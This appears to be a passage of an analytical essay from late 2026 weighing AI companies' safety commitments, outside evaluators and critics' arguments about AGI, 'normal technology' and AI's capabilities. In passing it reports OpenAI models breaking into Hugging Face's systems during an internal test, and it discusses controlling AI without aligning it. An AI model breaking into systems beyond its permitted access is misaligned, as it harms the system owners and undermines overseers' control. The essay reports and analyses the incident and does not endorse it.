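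Anthropic's record on the last question is its main weakness. In November 2026, just before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement declaring that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

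This point doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A promise to pause is valuable because it holds when pausing is hard, and Anthropic dropped its promise as competition intensified. Amodei maintains that Anthropic's overall record supports its strategy, but he describes the new steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so readers who remember February have reason to discount them. He could respond by stating in advance the conditions under which Anthropic would end the 14-day wait.

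OpenAI's proposal is harder to score because much of it is still missing. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. But OpenAI hasn't said who would decide that control was about to be lost. The Rupture Brief observes that their essay names neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer. OpenAI could improve its score without waiting for anyone by publishing a first limit for itself and letting an outsider test its models against that limit.

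The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has plenty of signatories but weak obligations. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before the standards are set. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor has a reason not to offend the company that chooses and pays it. But the accord covers Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs have been much less keen on slowing down.

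Embedded evaluators do well on all four questions if they are truly independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, each working within an agreed scope. They also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR's finding that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress is a good sign of METR's independence, since it gave Anthropic's critics a number to use against the company.

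Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can publish a damning report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Amodei's draft law would give the power to stop a training run to the government or to testers it licenses. Until Congress passes a similar law, Anthropic can continue training despite a damning report from METR.

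## Do the critics' own framings stand up?

Critics of the AI companies also write manifestos, coin slogans and choose what to leave out. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared how three camps write about AI's risks, with one text for each:

- *Existential-risk proponents*: *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.
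- *Accelerationists*, who want AI developed as fast as possible: Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023).
- *Critical AI scholars*, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and exploited labour: the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

The researchers looked for prominent organisations that publish manifesto-like statements. They picked MIRI as the largest and most established in its camp, and DAIR as a well-known critical organisation. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so Andreessen represents them. They compared the three on four dimensions.

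| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments act | Endless growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Everyone loses; survival comes first | Builders lead; ambition and markets come first | Communities lead; care and fairness come first |
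| Science and technology | A force that could escape human control | The answer to every material problem | Political, because it depends on who builds and uses it |
| Who can change course | Governments together, with a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Grassroots movements |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are determinists, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. They include DAIR, even though it openly rejects inevitability, because it expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

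This stretches the word too far. A doctor who says that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist. By this standard, almost anyone who calls for action is a determinist. The texts also differ in purpose. DAIR's is about how to do research, including paying the people who take part, so it naturally says less about superintelligence than MIRI's does.

The comparison is more useful for showing what each camp leaves out. Andreessen dismisses worried people as Luddites or communists, so he never has to consider who might lose from growth. MIRI offers a choice between shutdown and extinction, with little room for other outcomes, and would leave the decisions to governments and experts. DAIR gives communities the right to refuse a harmful system, but in Oldenburg and Papyshev's account it doesn't explain what they could do if somebody elsewhere built the system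 anyway.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments record what AI actually does, test policies on a small scale and correct them. Their model is nuclear power, where American regulators revised the rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They acknowledge MIRI's reply that an AI catastrophe might allow no second chance, but they leave the question open. Their proposal works only if people survive the accidents they are supposed to learn from.

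### AGI as an excuse

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, object to the executives' central term, AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that companies define it to suit their business, and that people now say "AGI" to inspire the awe that "AI" inspired before marketers overused it.

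Hanna and Bender see two practical effects. One is that people trust a program that is good at one thing to do quite different work. Gavin Newsom has suggested that AI could solve California's traffic problems and homelessness, and Eric Schmidt has said we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The other is that AGI becomes "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". For example, Altman has imagined giving everyone a share of computing power, but Hanna and Bender object that this wouldn't meet anyone's needs.

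The AI Now Institute explains the excuse by calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promoters describe something so powerful that every other use of money or effort seems less important. People who used to promise technical fixes at least had to show how their product would solve the problem, but promoters of AGI can say that AGI will work out the solution.

Schmidt's argument about the climate depends on four conditions. AGI has to arrive in time, and a shortage of ideas has to be what is holding climate policy back. Governments and voters then have to act on AGI's advice, and the emissions it saves have to exceed those from building and running it. Better models make it more likely that AGI will arrive in time, but they do little to make governments and voters follow its advice. The AI Now Institute similarly says that solving climate change will take political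 will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes.

The institute also worries about who counts as an expert. Nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. When executives predict that AGI will transform all work, the change becomes something done to such people, and they lose their part in planning it.

Hanna and Bender's rhetoric is less careful. They tell readers to ask, whenever anyone discusses AGI's promise or threat, which problems the speaker wants to paper over. This assumes bad motives and gives an honest speaker no way to disprove them. They also write that many people who focus on AGI want to abandon all other scientific and socially useful work. They then quote Andreessen on falling wages and prices and Altman on computing power, but neither man's remarks show that he wants this.

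### What does "normal" mean?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be as important as electricity, which they also call normal. They reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species that will decide its own future. They expect its largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

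Their argument divides progress into four stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with programming. Researchers invent a method, the language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Eventually people and organisations adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), the two men give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although everybody can see the drawbacks.

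Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because a better model can't remove limits that lie outside it. AI's slow effect on employment so far fits their view well. But they also describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, which makes it hard to test, a weakness it shares with Belsunces Gonçalves's theory of deep hype. To their credit, they add two testable predictions, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

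Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in the guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. A year later, METR found that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. "Nowhere close" no longer seems right, although this falls short of a machine redesigning itself without help. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now list the prospects of self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about.

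They also wrote that AI's benefits and risks appear during deployment, not development. But OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 during an internal test, before any deployment. A more capable model could do more harm in the same way.

Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals either, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a May 2026 post in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and base their case on *resilience*, meaning defences spread throughout society. Restricting nuclear weapons was at least partly feasible because they need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and rival countries can catch up within months, so they think trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation would keep failing. This is a serious argument, but it requires institutions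 to improve their defences quickly, and Kapoor and Narayanan base their economic forecast on institutions being slow. They recognise the difficulty and blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for part of it.

The main opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members dispute six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could manage the danger by controlling AI systems without aligning them. The dispute over control may depend on companies' behaviour as much as on engineering, because a method of control helps only if companies use it properly.

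The word "normal" is itself persuasive, because it makes a contested forecast sound like common sense and puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects something unusual. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they thought it wouldn't convey their opposition to talk of superintelligence. A legal scholar predicted in a Jotwell review that the phrase would work as a bumper sticker and that people would misread it. The reviewer added that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so a company can't fairly cite it against those laws. Some critics of AI reject the word altogether. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, notes that the pair's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and that calling AI normal is a very different rhetorical move.

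The 2026 article by Kapoor and colleagues uses a more familiar device, a chart with one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking the bottlenecks seriously. Both sound like virtues, and the article puts its own view in the corner that has both. It places many AI chief executives in the corner that ignores bottlenecks, and its example is the compressed century of progress in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. But Amodei names five bottlenecks in that essay. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how much such limits will slow AI down, and the chart makes it look as though he hadn't thought of them.

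### Are the critics right about the machines?

Many critics claim in the same article both that an author hides a company's interests and that AI can or can't do certain things. We can check the first claim by reading the author's essay closely, but to check the second we have to look at what AI has done.

When Altman said in July 2026 that we were "in the singularity", Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* with one argument about wording and one about capability. They argue that calling the Hugging Face incident a case of AI "going rogue" blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineering. This point holds however capable the models are. They also argue that today's AI can't make itself smarter, because a model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends. That is true of a single model in use, but it can still write code and run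 experiments that help to produce a smarter successor, and models at the leading laboratories now do a good deal of this.

Other critics made broader claims in 2025. Hanna and Bender wrote that chatbots are good at "predicting words from other words". The AI Now Institute, drawing on Bender, the political scientist Henry Farrell and others, wrote that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) called current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts".

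A result from October 2026 is a good test of these claims. The *3SUM* problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 11, the first three do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as much work. Researchers had failed for decades to lower the exponent and came to assume that nobody could. They made the same assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps. They used both assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

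Both assumptions were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Claude discovered the algorithm behind both, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean. The practical gain is tiny, since for a billion numbers the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting the method's extra overhead. But the theoretical gain is large, because the reasoning that researchers had used to show that other problems were hard now gives faster ways to solve many of them.

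Claude can't have copied the algorithm, since nobody had one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches and failed. Claude did remix earlier work, since its method modifies a 1982 algorithm that uses an algebraic identity published in 1981. But mathematicians also work this way. The claim that AI can't create is therefore false, unless a new result made from old parts doesn't count as creation. In that case people hardly create anything either, and the claim doesn't distinguish them from machines.

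People could also learn from the result. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The phrase "predicting words" describes pretraining accurately, and models still produce their answers a fragment at a time. But we can learn little from this about what models can do, just as we learn little about a novel from knowing that its author typed it one letter at a time. The phrase also leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote.

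El Louadi's evidence also has problems. He argues that AI companies are paying more for less, because annual gains on a widely used multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But scores on such a test can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also classes "300M+ jobs at risk" as an observed harm, although it is a forecast, and he criticises others for relying on forecasts. His claim that no AI system has improved itself continuously without people in charge still appears to be true.

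The claim that AGI lacks a technical basis is harder to judge, because there is no agreed definition to test it against. The AI Now Institute cites a survey in which 84% of AI researchers thought the networks behind today's large models were not enough to reach AGI. The institute also complained that AI companies were relying on exams with grand names and closed-ended questions, which are a poor guide to whether a machine can invent anything. That complaint was reasonable in 2025, but models have since solved open problems, which have no answer key. A mathematical discovery doesn't refute the surveyed researchers, however, and models haven't cured cancer or fixed the climate, which were the institute's examples of what companies promise.

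The models also still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

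The researchers, who work at Google, built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it makes the models look less reliable than a random set of easy questions would. Even so, small error rates matter in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. An employer would need people or software to check its work, which is one reason adoption might be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

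Critics can still usefully challenge companies' exaggerated claims about AI without denying that the technology is improving. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had also released neither the prompt nor the code, and it hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing programs. The group nonetheless concluded that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

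### If the machines are as good as advertised

Critics of AI can object to its errors or to what it does when it works. For example, parents who oppose facial recognition in their children's classroom because it confuses one child with another lose the argument once the software becomes accurate. If they object because they don't want anyone to track their children all day, greater accuracy strengthens their case.

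Critics who say there is little behind AI's promise have chosen the wrong framing. The AI Now Institute wrote that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", and compared the present boom with a Reagan-era computing programme that spent a billion dollars and failed. In late 2026 neither point is convincing. This kind of criticism can also discredit better arguments. A reader who hears that chatbots only predict words, and then learns what Claude did with 3SUM, may stop listening when the same critics ask who owns Claude.

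The critics' objections about power matter more if the technology works. El Louadi cites an estimate that four companies control 90% of the computing power for AI. If AI were useless, that concentration would mainly affect the companies' investors, but if it can do much of the world's research and office work, those companies could decide who gets to use it, at what price and for what purposes. Hanna and Bender's question about what people will live on also becomes more urgent if machines can do most jobs.

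The argument for consulting nurses has two parts. The first is that nurses know things about patients that software engineers don't, which would weaken as an argument if AI came to know more about patient care than nurses do. The second is that nurses and patients have to live with the results, which would remain true however much AI knew. Even if a hospital one day had a system that planned every shift and treatment better than its staff could, somebody would still have to decide whether to spend the savings on more nurses, lower bills or a dividend.
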